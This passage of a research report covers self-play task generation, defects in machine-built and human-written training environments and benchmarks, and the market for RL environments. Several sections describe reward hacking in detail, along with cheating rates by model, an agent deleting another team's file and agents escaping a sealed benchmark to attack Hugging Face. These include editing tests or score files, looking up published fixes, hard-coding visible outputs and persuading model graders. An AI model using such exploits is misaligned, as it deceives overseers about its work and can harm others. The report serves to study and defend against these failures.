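| Solvable only with help | 14 | 0 | 0.88 − 0 = 0.88 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Regret distinguishes impossible environments from those the model can solve only with a hint. But it is highest for the latter, which give no training signal because the model trains on its attempts without the hint. This may be why the reward Liu and colleagues used gives regret a weight of only 0.4. The other 0.6 depends on the success rate without the hint, and this part of the reward is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. The acting model is instead rewarded for completing the task.

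The team trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters to design and play text-based reasoning games. For each new environment, the designer received one of 15,000 mathematics and science texts and could draw on a memory of past environments with high regret. The table gives average scores on eight held-out tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. The fixed pool consists of games that the same untrained model wrote in advance, and RLVE is a set of 400 hand-built environments.

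| Model size | Untrained | Fixed pool | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Most of the largest model's improvement was on reasoning puzzles, the tests closest to the training games. The model gained 5.4 points on a science test and 4.1 on a coding test, but only about 1 point on competition mathematics. In a separate run with simulated tools, its score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench.

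SPADE's gains lasted until late in the 400-step run. Without the memory or the documents, performance peaked near step 111 and then declined. With a fixed pool of games made by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, it peaked near step 175 at an average of 53.0. These comparisons use each version's best checkpoint on the same eight tests, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

The effect of training the designer is harder to tell, because the team didn't remove that training alone. When they removed both the training and the memory, the average fell to 40.5, well below the untrained model's score. They also compared two rewards for the designer. With the alternative, which measured how far the success rate on an environment differed from the recent average for similar ones, the average reached 55.9. So the choice of reward had some effect here, unlike in Meta's experiment. Even with the full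 method, only about a third of the environments late in training had success rates between 20% and 80%.

### How self-made tasks go wrong

With R-Zero, if the solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the mistake is treated as the correct answer and training reinforces it. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared two safeguards: better rewards and a strict filter on which tasks enter training. The filter kept training stable with every reward they tried, including one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. No reward kept training stable without the filter. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, giving the task-setter access to correct answers made training collapse faster.

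A task-setter could also earn a high reward with tasks that teach little or nothing. Wei and colleagues describe a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the repairer does, and a task-setter that keeps asking for longer multiplications, which holds the success rate on target but covers only one skill. They present these as theoretical risks, and a model that doesn't understand its training setup may never discover such strategies. A random test would have about zero regret, because a hint wouldn't help, but one that passed half the time would still earn the part of SPADE's reward that depends on the success rate.

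A question can seem difficult only because its wording is confusing. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* argues that R-Zero's reward measures only how uncertain the solver is, so an ambiguous question that splits the answers evenly would earn the maximum reward. Regret has a similar weakness, because an environment that leaves out an essential fact and puts it in the hint would score well. SPADE's instructions for single-answer puzzles require the designer to state everything the player needs. During training, the share of physics environments that opened by giving the relevant formula fell from 25% to 5%. Without the formula, the model has to work out more for itself, and the gain on the science test suggests that at least some of the added difficulty was useful.

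Self-made tasks also tend to become repetitive. Late in a SPADE run without the documents, the designer produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. By one measure of variety, 100 environments from that run were equivalent to only 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when the designer had documents. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's questions also stopped changing in substance early in training, and that standard measures of word variety didn't detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports more sustained improvement from using a memory of earlier questions to penalise repetition, and from measuring variety by the skills involved.

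Variety alone isn't enough, though. The SPADE version with neither designer training nor memory kept its documents and produced equally varied environments, but it had the worst score. Difficulty is also hard to control in subjects without a reliable checker. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that the task-setter then has no dependable success rate to aim for and may alternate between setting trivial and impossible tasks.

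Tasks can be valid, varied and suitably difficult but still unlike real work. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), Choi, Kaya and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plant and repair bugs in 900 short Python tasks. They tested it on 127 other tasks, each with bugs made by people, by models, and by people editing a model's code. Its performance improved at first and later declined, especially on bugs that people made or helped make.

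Their remedy was a set of 900 reference bugs from the same kinds of sources. The bug-setter earned extra reward for writing bugs that resembled them, and the repairer sometimes practised on them directly. The average repair rate was 25.8% before training, 29.1% after ordinary self-play and 36.1% after self-play with both of these safeguards. Either safeguard alone raised the self-play rate by less than two percentage points, and even 50 reference bugs helped. Most of the improvement was on bugs that models had written. On human-written bugs, the rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, although it reached 67.5% when all the reference bugs came from people.

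### Self-made tasks and real material

The best self-made tasks have matched or beaten tasks that people wrote or selected, but the strongest results still relied on real material. Meta's bug-setter worked in real repositories, and SPADE lost more than half of its gain without the documents. In SWE-growth, self-play needed only 101 real issues to reach 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro. Imitating a teacher on more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks reached 30.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between test runs. On Terminal-Bench, self-play had a much larger lead, scoring 17.2% against 9.8%.

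Absolute Zero is the main exception, since it needed only a Python interpreter. Wei and colleagues argue that this approach limits what a model can learn, because someone who could only experiment with Python might master the language but would never learn what is in real projects. They also doubt that self-play can improve communication with people, because two copies of a model could develop a private shorthand that works between them. They advise against using self-play to train language skills without continued exposure to human writing.

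## How often are machine-built environments faulty, and can the faults be caught?

Generated environments often look finished when they aren't. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites with 6,842 tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks were solvable at first, but automatic checking and repair raised that share to 94.8%. Coding tasks built from human-written bug reports and tests also have high defect rates, even after experts have screened them.

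### Defects in generated websites

The 500 sites imitate shops, social networks, banks, schools, health services and government offices. Each has 15 to 30 pages and a database. The grader marks a task complete when the site's data meets the condition set for that task.

Zhang and colleagues looked for four kinds of defect. Structural defects are broken links and unreachable pages, such as a checkout link that leads nowhere. Semantic defects are content that makes no sense, such as a price listed as "TBD". Consistency defects are contradictions between pages, such as a product that costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page. Feasibility defects are gaps in the steps a task requires, such as an "Add to cart" button that doesn't respond.

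The raw sites averaged 12.4 defects, of which 4.9 blocked a task. Semantic and structural defects were the most common. Feasibility defects were rarer but the most likely to make a task impossible, so the number of defects is a poor measure of how usable a site is.

A program checks whether a task is possible by trying every available action from the starting page, then every action from each resulting page, up to a fixed number of steps. The task counts as possible if some sequence of actions meets the completion condition.

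The repair system first runs scripts that check links and data types and confirm that every field on a page exists in the database. Four copies of GPT-4, one for each kind of defect, then look for problems the scripts miss. The system ranks the reported defects and starts with those that cause others, since one missing database field can break several pages. It edits only the affected part of the site, then rechecks the surrounding pages and tasks. Three rounds of repair cut the average number of defects from 12.4 to 4.2 and raised the share of tasks that could be completed from 48.6% to 90.7%, with little improvement from further rounds.

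The team compared the full method with simpler ones on the same sites:

| Checking method | Defects per site | Tasks with a solution | Tasks people completed | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Scripts only | 9.8 | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One GPT-4 checker | 6.2 | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Majority vote of five GPT-4 checks | 5.8 | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
| AutoGen, a general multi-agent system | 5.1 | 88.7% | 89.2% | 28 |
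| Full method | 3.3 | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

The most convincing result is that people's success rate rose from 36.9% to 91.4%. The 94.8% is a less independent test, because the repair system keeps working until its search finds a solution to every task, so the figure partly measures the method against its own target. AutoGen came close to the full method, which suggests that having several checkers matters more than the details of this design. Scripts alone made slightly more tasks possible than on the unchecked sites, but people completed fewer, 27.2% compared with 36.9%.

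The checks also made the sites more useful for training. The team used PPO to train a very small model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on held-out sites. It completed 58.7% of tasks after training with the full method. Removing the feasibility checker reduced the share of tasks that were possible by about a fifth, to 75.6%, and cut the trained model's success rate by about a third, to 38.5%.

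Under GRPO with pass-or-fail scores, an impossible task mostly wastes computing power. The system in this experiment gave partial credit for progress, so the model could learn from attempts at impossible tasks, and some of what it learned was presumably wrong.

A site can also be poor for training even when nearly all its tasks are possible. On these sites, a language model writes each lasting change to the database, such as a new order, and a program checks the change before accepting it. Without that program, 93.9% of tasks were still possible, but 14.3% of the changes broke the site's rules, and the trained model's success rate fell to 48.1%.

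Current models would probably produce fewer defects and catch more of them than GPT-4 did. But defects also occur outside research prototypes. A researcher at an AI laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that builders routinely generate buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

### Faults in tests that people wrote

SWE-bench is a useful comparison because people wrote its bug reports and tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked in *UTBoost* whether the tests were too lenient. For each task, they had GPT-4o choose where to add tests and generate 61 sets of them, at an average cost of $1.60. They then ran the new tests on the reference solution and on coding agents' repairs that the original grader had accepted. Wherever the results differed, two of the researchers worked out why.

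One task is to repair seaborn, a library for drawing charts, so that it can fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covers only data with missing values in both x and y. A repair by an IBM coding agent passes that test but stops with an error on a new one, where only x has missing values.

The new tests showed that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that were too weak. Of the 584 accepted repairs that agents had submitted for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

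Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. When a test's output ran over two lines, the program sometimes recorded a line of description as the test's name and missed the real test. Such errors appeared in the lists of required tests for 54.2% of Verified tasks. A corrected program exposed 79 wrongly accepted repairs. Across Verified and a smaller set called SWE-bench Lite, the new tests and the corrected program together revealed 345 wrong repairs.

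OpenAI looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a bug in the code checker pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original developer fixed all three at once.

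The flawed tasks make up about 16.4% of the benchmark, or 82 tasks. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Three developers had already approved every task in Verified. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models pass 80.3% of all the tasks, so if the estimate is right, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably come from incomplete fixes that weak tests accept, and others may be lucky guesses.

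| Tasks | Who wrote the tests | What counted as a fault | Share with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated websites, raw | A model | No solution found | 51.4% |
| Generated websites, repaired | A model | No solution found | 5.2% |
| Scale-SWE | Developers and an agent | Judged invalid by doctoral students | 6% of 100 |
| SWE-bench | Developers | Failed OpenAI's strict screening | 68.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Developers | Serious flaw in a task that o3 often failed | at least 16.4% |
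| SWE-bench Verified | Developers | Tests too weak | at least 5.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Developers | Judged broken by engineers | 34.1% |

These figures don't show that models write better tasks than people, because each audit used its own definition of a fault. The Scale-SWE figure also comes from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%, or 2,000 to 13,000 of its 100,000 tasks. In addition, developers originally wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check one specific change for colleagues who already knew the background, and the benchmark's builders later reused those tests as graders.

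A machine-built collection that reuses such tests inherits their faults, but writing new tests can avoid some of them. Scale-SWE, for example, forbids its test writer to call newly added functions, to try to prevent the fault seen in the pylint task.

A project's developers may reject even a correct repair. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review repairs that the automatic grader had passed. The maintainers would not have merged many of these repairs.

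### What a faulty grader does to training

Let *a* be the share of wrong attempts that a grader accepts, and *b* the share of right attempts that it rejects. If every attempt scores 1 or 0, a right attempt earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The expected difference between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

The gap between the share of correct answers a grader accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts is 1 for a perfect grader. *CodeContests-O* has a false acceptance rate of 9.1% and a false rejection rate of 10.6%, so its gap is 0.80. If the two rates add up to 100%, the scores don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and if they add up to more, training favours wrong answers. On the CodeContests problems whose original tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions, the gap was at most 0.1, and it was negative where the tests also accepted more than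 10% of wrong ones.

The formula treats the two errors alike, but their effects differ greatly when right answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts. If the grader rejects a tenth of the right answers and makes no other mistake, it rewards 1.8% of attempts, all of them right. If it instead accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, it rewards the 2% of attempts that are right and another 9.8% that are wrong. The gap is 0.9 in both cases, but in the second, 83% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

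The same arithmetic applies to exploits, meaning attempts that earn a reward through reward hacking. If a model solves a task in a share *s* of its attempts and exploits the grader in a share *e*, the exploits' share of all rewarded attempts is

e / (s + e)

If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts and uses an exploit in 1%, a third of the rewarded attempts are exploits. If it solves the task in 30% of attempts and the exploit rate stays the same, the share is about 3%.

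| Attempts that solve the task | Exploits in 0.1% of attempts | Exploits in 1% | Exploits in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 2% | 5% | 33% | 71% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |

### Why hard tasks are the most exposed

GRPO makes the imbalance worse because it gives rare successes more weight. If an exploit is the only success in a group of eight, its advantage is about +2.65. If it is one of six successes, its advantage is about +0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces the same exploit more than four times as strongly on the harder task.

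GRPO reinforces exploits and real solutions equally on any one task, but an exploit such as editing the test files may work on hundreds of tasks, while a real repair usually fixes only one bug. Over a long training run, the model therefore gets far more practice at the exploit than at any single repair.

Choosing tasks by their pass rate can also favour broken tasks. Builders often drop tasks that a model never solves and keep those it solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. This filter removes impossible tasks that have no loophole, but it keeps an impossible task if the model finds a loophole in 3% of its attempts. Such a task looks hard but useful, even though every reward it gives is for cheating.

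Over-strict graders cause a similar problem by making unfair tasks look hard. More than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed were flawed. In AutoGym, repairs reduced the share of hard tasks from 57% to 39%. A developer who selects the hardest tasks from an unchecked collection will therefore tend to select the broken ones.

### How models exploit graders, and how often

In many exploits, the model finds the answer instead of working it out. It may search the web for a published solution, or look through a repository's later history for the developer's fix. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, the use of information the model would not have in the real situation. In other exploits, the model interferes with the grading, for instance by changing the tests or the file that holds the score. It can also write code that gives the expected outputs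 for the tests it can see and does nothing useful otherwise. When a second model is the grader, persuasive writing may be enough to get a good score.

Some exploits achieve the stated goal but cause damage the grader doesn't check for. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, asked agents to free up space in a shared store of build files. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

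Current models differ enormously in how often they do such things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others that Faisal reports:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
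| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

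These rates are for finished models in Gray Swan's own scenarios, and a model may cheat more or less often during training. But even the lowest rate would matter on a hard task. If a model exploited a grader in 0.8% of attempts and solved the task in 2%, 29% of its rewards would come from exploits.

The setting and instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even among those that saw an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% cheated.

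Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. In August, Anthropic researchers found that models that learn to cheat during training can go on to more serious misconduct.

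### Running the reference solution and wrong solutions

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. The simplest defence is to remove the opportunity for it. For its own SWE-bench tests, Epoch AI deletes all project history from after the bug report and blocks network access, so a model can't look up the fix. It also drops 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers.

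The easiest way to check a grader is to run the reference solution. If the solution fails, the task is impossible, the environment is broken or the grader is wrong. But this check can't detect tests that are too strict, because the reference solution meets all their hidden requirements. In the pylint task, for example, the developer's own fix contains `get_annotation`. The reference solutions for the tasks OpenAI rejected passed their tests, so running those solutions would not have exposed any of the unfair tests.

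To check for the opposite error, builders can run deliberately wrong solutions and see whether the tests reject them. The simplest wrong solution is to change nothing, so builders confirm that the tests fail on the unrepaired code. More plausible mistakes are a harder check. In the pagination example, a builder could submit the version that drops the last item and see whether any test fails. Yu and colleagues used real mistakes by coding agents, and they found each of their 26 weak tasks only because some agent had already submitted a wrong repair that passed.

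A builder can also write tests to catch particular mistakes, as HardTests did. This helped, but about a fifth of the programs these tests accepted from a small model were still wrong.

### Blind solves and deliberate attacks

In a blind solve, a person or a second model attempts the task without seeing the reference solution or the hidden tests. A success shows that the task is possible and that the instructions contain enough information. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero might be impossible unless someone had solved it blind.

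A failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be flawed or just hard. Of the 138 tasks that o3 often failed, 59.4% were flawed, so repeated failure is a good reason to inspect a task. But the reviewers found no serious flaw in the other 40.6%, and a builder who discarded every failed task would lose many of the best hard ones.

To be blind, the solver must also have no memory of the task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter was introduced in version 4.1 of Django, a framework for building websites. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. A model that remembers a task can make it look fair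 when it isn't, which is a risk for any task built from public code.

A builder can look for loopholes by telling a model to get the highest score it can without doing the work. The builder then closes each loophole and repeats the attack. *RubricArmor* does this for rubrics before training begins. A founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes many rounds.

When an attack finds no loopholes, the grader may be sound or the attacker may be weak. Planting loopholes can help distinguish the two cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to command-line tasks, designed so that a program can detect when a model uses one. It measures how often leading models cheat and whether warnings in the instructions reduce cheating, including through tricks the warnings don't mention. A builder could use the same technique to estimate what share of loopholes an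 attacking model finds, although planted loopholes may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

### Reading tasks and attempts

Reading a sample of tasks can reveal faults that no automatic check was designed to find, and models can now do much of the reading. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI first used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests, inspecting the code and studying failed attempts. A researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were judged broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken.

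If the engineers were right, the agents and researcher caught at most 80% of the broken tasks that the filter selected. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the filter may have missed other broken tasks.

Reading the attempts can catch cheating that gets past the grader. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a model to read each attempt's reasoning and actions and mark any cheating. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it missed. They treat the resulting rates of cheating as minimums. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool found, but that doesn't find the cases the tool missed.

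In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers and the agents disagreed most over tests that are too weak. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%, or about 30. Weak tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones because they don't produce suspicious failures. They also reward a model for incomplete work more directly than any other fault.

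## Who buys and sells environments, and what do they cost?

A few AI developers buy most of the environments on the market, and they pay far more for a task than it costs to generate one. EnvScaler's tasks cost six cents each and AutoGym's cost $2 to $4, while commercial buyers usually pay $200 to $2,000 a task. Much of the difference pays for human work, mainly by the experts who write the tasks and rubrics and the reviewers who check them.

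### The buyers

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a market analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the main customers. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a new company's first customer, and probably wants many interchangeable suppliers so that prices fall. OpenAI buys from fewer companies but spends more on data overall. At Google, individual research teams do the buying, and the company needs less imitation office software because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail.

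Newer AI laboratories, companies that train models for their own products, and Chinese developers also buy environments. Estimates of Chinese spending are rough. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. That figure covers all data services and does not separate out environments. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, puts China's core budget for advanced training data at only one to two billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. The two estimates presumably count different things.

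### The sellers

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies founded to sell environments. Almost all were at an early stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers.

Sellers specialise in different kinds of work. Mechanize focuses on software engineering tasks. HUD sells tools that turn an existing program, such as a browser or a game, into an environment by putting it in a container and translating the model's tool calls into clicks and keystrokes. Halluminate simulates financial work. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs builds imitation companies with code, support tickets, email and chat threads. Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in fields such as accounting and customer support. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*,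 its graders check both the result and how the model reached it, which Plato says prevents reward hacking.

Older data-labelling firms, including Surge, Mercor, Scale AI and Turing, have moved into the same business. Their advantage is labour, and one founder told Barber and Denain that they can staff a large project faster than an AI developer could hire for it. Scale AI was once among the largest suppliers, but several AI developers mostly stopped using it after Meta invested in it, because they didn't want a competitor to see what data they were buying. It still builds environments, and said in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involve them (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

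Some environments are free. Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public collection, and pays outside programmers to add to it. OpenEnv, an open-source project from Meta and Hugging Face, gives environments a common interface so that developers can share them more easily. Research collections such as SWE-smith are also public. Free tasks help smaller developers most. A leading developer gains no advantage over its rivals from tasks that everyone has, and its models may already have been trained on the answers.

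### What buyers pay

Most public information on prices comes from Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave more recent figures in a talk that appears in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain |
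| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000, with $2,000 as an example for law | Foody, in the Sequoia Capital talk |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | One person interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| A contract | $300,000 to $500,000, or often over $1 million a quarter | Two people interviewed by Barber and Denain |

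Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. That multiple makes sense if a seller could otherwise expect to sell the same task to four or five developers. Mercor builds custom tasks for single customers and has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made collections that it sells to several. Foody says newer laboratories mostly choose the ready-made collections.

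Replicas are a small part of the total cost. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas to develop ChatGPT Agent, its browser-using product. At $20,000 each, 300 replicas would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Tasks cost more in total because one replica can host hundreds of tasks, and tasks need replacing as the model improves.

The price of a task depends mostly on expert time. In Foody's example, a task that takes ten hours to write at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

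Chinese buyers pay broadly similar sums for a different product, records of people using software. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete record of a piece of work.

### Plans, claims and documented sums

The largest figure in circulation comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report doesn't establish how much Anthropic went on to spend. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

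Mercor's revenue is the nearest thing to a documented total. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of general-purpose models, according to a financial document reported by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At that rate, these developers together would pay Mercor about $1.1 billion a year, which includes rubrics, evaluations and hourly expert work as well as environments. Anthropic's reported plan would therefore have been very large for this market, though not impossible, since Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge's annual revenue is also close to $1 billion.

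Sellers often quote annualised revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. Mercor's $2 billion figure for June is annualised. It implies revenue of about $167 million that month, compared with an average of about $102 million a month over the half-year. Both figures can be right if sales rose quickly, but Mercor has not yet earned $2 billion in any year.

Foody also said that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At the $2,000 he mentioned for legal tasks, one such customer would pay $100 million a month, which is nearly all of Mercor's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026. So either orders of that size are rare or most of the tasks in them cost far less than $2,000.

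### The deals of 2026

Investors put money into both specialists and the larger data firms during 2026:

| Company | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deeptune | Raised $43 million in March; Mercor bought it in July | Announced, purchase price undisclosed |
| Patronus AI | Raised $50 million in June | Announced |
| Bespoke Labs | Disclosed $40 million in July, including an earlier round | Announced |
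| AfterQuery | Valuation rose from $300 million in April to $3.2 billion in September | Second figure from press reports |
| UniPat (China) | Discussed raising about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in September | Press reports |
| Halluminate | Raised $30 million in October | Announced |
| Plato | Raised $16 million in October | Announced |
| Mercor | Raised $750 million in November at a $20 billion valuation | Announced |

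The AfterQuery figures come from TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, and Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) describes the Mercor round. In October another data firm, micro1, announced a plan to spend $1 billion on companies' internal data, which it would use to build environments.

Halluminate has nine employees. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that the company was profitable and that its annualised revenue had passed the "mid-eight figures", or very roughly $50 million. That would be more than $5 million per employee, although the company also relies on a network of outside experts. Wu bases the figure on a quarter's revenue from work that customers have received and paid for, so it is firmer than a forecast, but it is still the seller's own account. He also says that four of the five leading American developers of closed models are customers.

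Mercor's experts write tasks and rubrics, and its purchase of Deeptune added a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, had invested in Deeptune a few months before the deal. He told Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, that a possible acquisition was the main reason for his investment.

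### Must environments double in complexity every six to eight months?

Wu estimates that Halluminate's environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training the best models. By complexity he means longer attempts, harder reasoning and more files. At that pace, complexity would be about 2.8 to 4 times as high after a year.

In one of Halluminate's test tasks, the model must revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms change along the way, so it has to find the latest instructions and leave the other provisions alone. The task is one of 88 about company acquisitions, on which the best of seven leading models averaged 51% in August 2026.

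The effect on cost depends on which part of the complexity grows. If expert time grew at the same rate, Foody's ten-hour task would take 28 to 40 hours a year later and cost $4,200 to $6,000, up from $1,500. But a model can write another hundred files cheaply. Deciding which of two conflicting emails should govern a contract is harder to automate, because the grader is correct only if that decision is.

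Wu's figure is an estimate from one company in one field, and sellers benefit when buyers believe that old environments expire quickly. The general direction fits the training experiments, in which models soon solved most of a fixed set of problems. But those experiments don't show a regular doubling, and there is no agreed unit for measuring "complexity".

### What models generate and what people still do

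Mercor's legal environments show how sellers divide the work between people and models. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the documents it would involve, including their file sizes. Models help write the emails and files, which Mercor loads into imitations of Google's office software. The lawyers then write tasks and rubrics with a model's help. To check a rubric, Mercor has the customer's model attempt the task ten times, scores the attempts, and uses AI agents and people to judge whether the scores are right.

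Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, according to Foody. Those salaries don't include the much larger sums it pays outside experts, which are about two-thirds of its revenue. The experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing all expert pay from the first half of the year by those hours gives an upper limit of about $164 an hour for their average pay, so the $400 an hour that some attorneys can earn is exceptional.

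Foody's case for paying people is that a model can't reliably identify its own mistakes. If it writes the rubric for a task at the limit of its ability, he says, it might get half the criteria wrong, which would make the scores too noisy for training. He allows some exceptions. Programs can check much of mathematics and code, an attacking model can test a defending one in cybersecurity, and a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes.

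Foody has an interest in this argument because he sells expert labour, but the medical experiments give it some support. In those experiments, model-written rubrics matched doctors' rubrics only when the model had a reference answer. An expert might therefore need to supply only the answer and leave the rubric to a model. That would save some expert time, though the answer may be the hardest part to produce.

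Realism is another reason to pay people. A model can invent a plausible law firm, but someone who has worked at a real one knows which documents would be missing and which instructions would conflict. Buyers also pay for access to real material. Kourabi and Patel believe some failed start-ups find buyers only because they own private code that can be used to build coding tasks.

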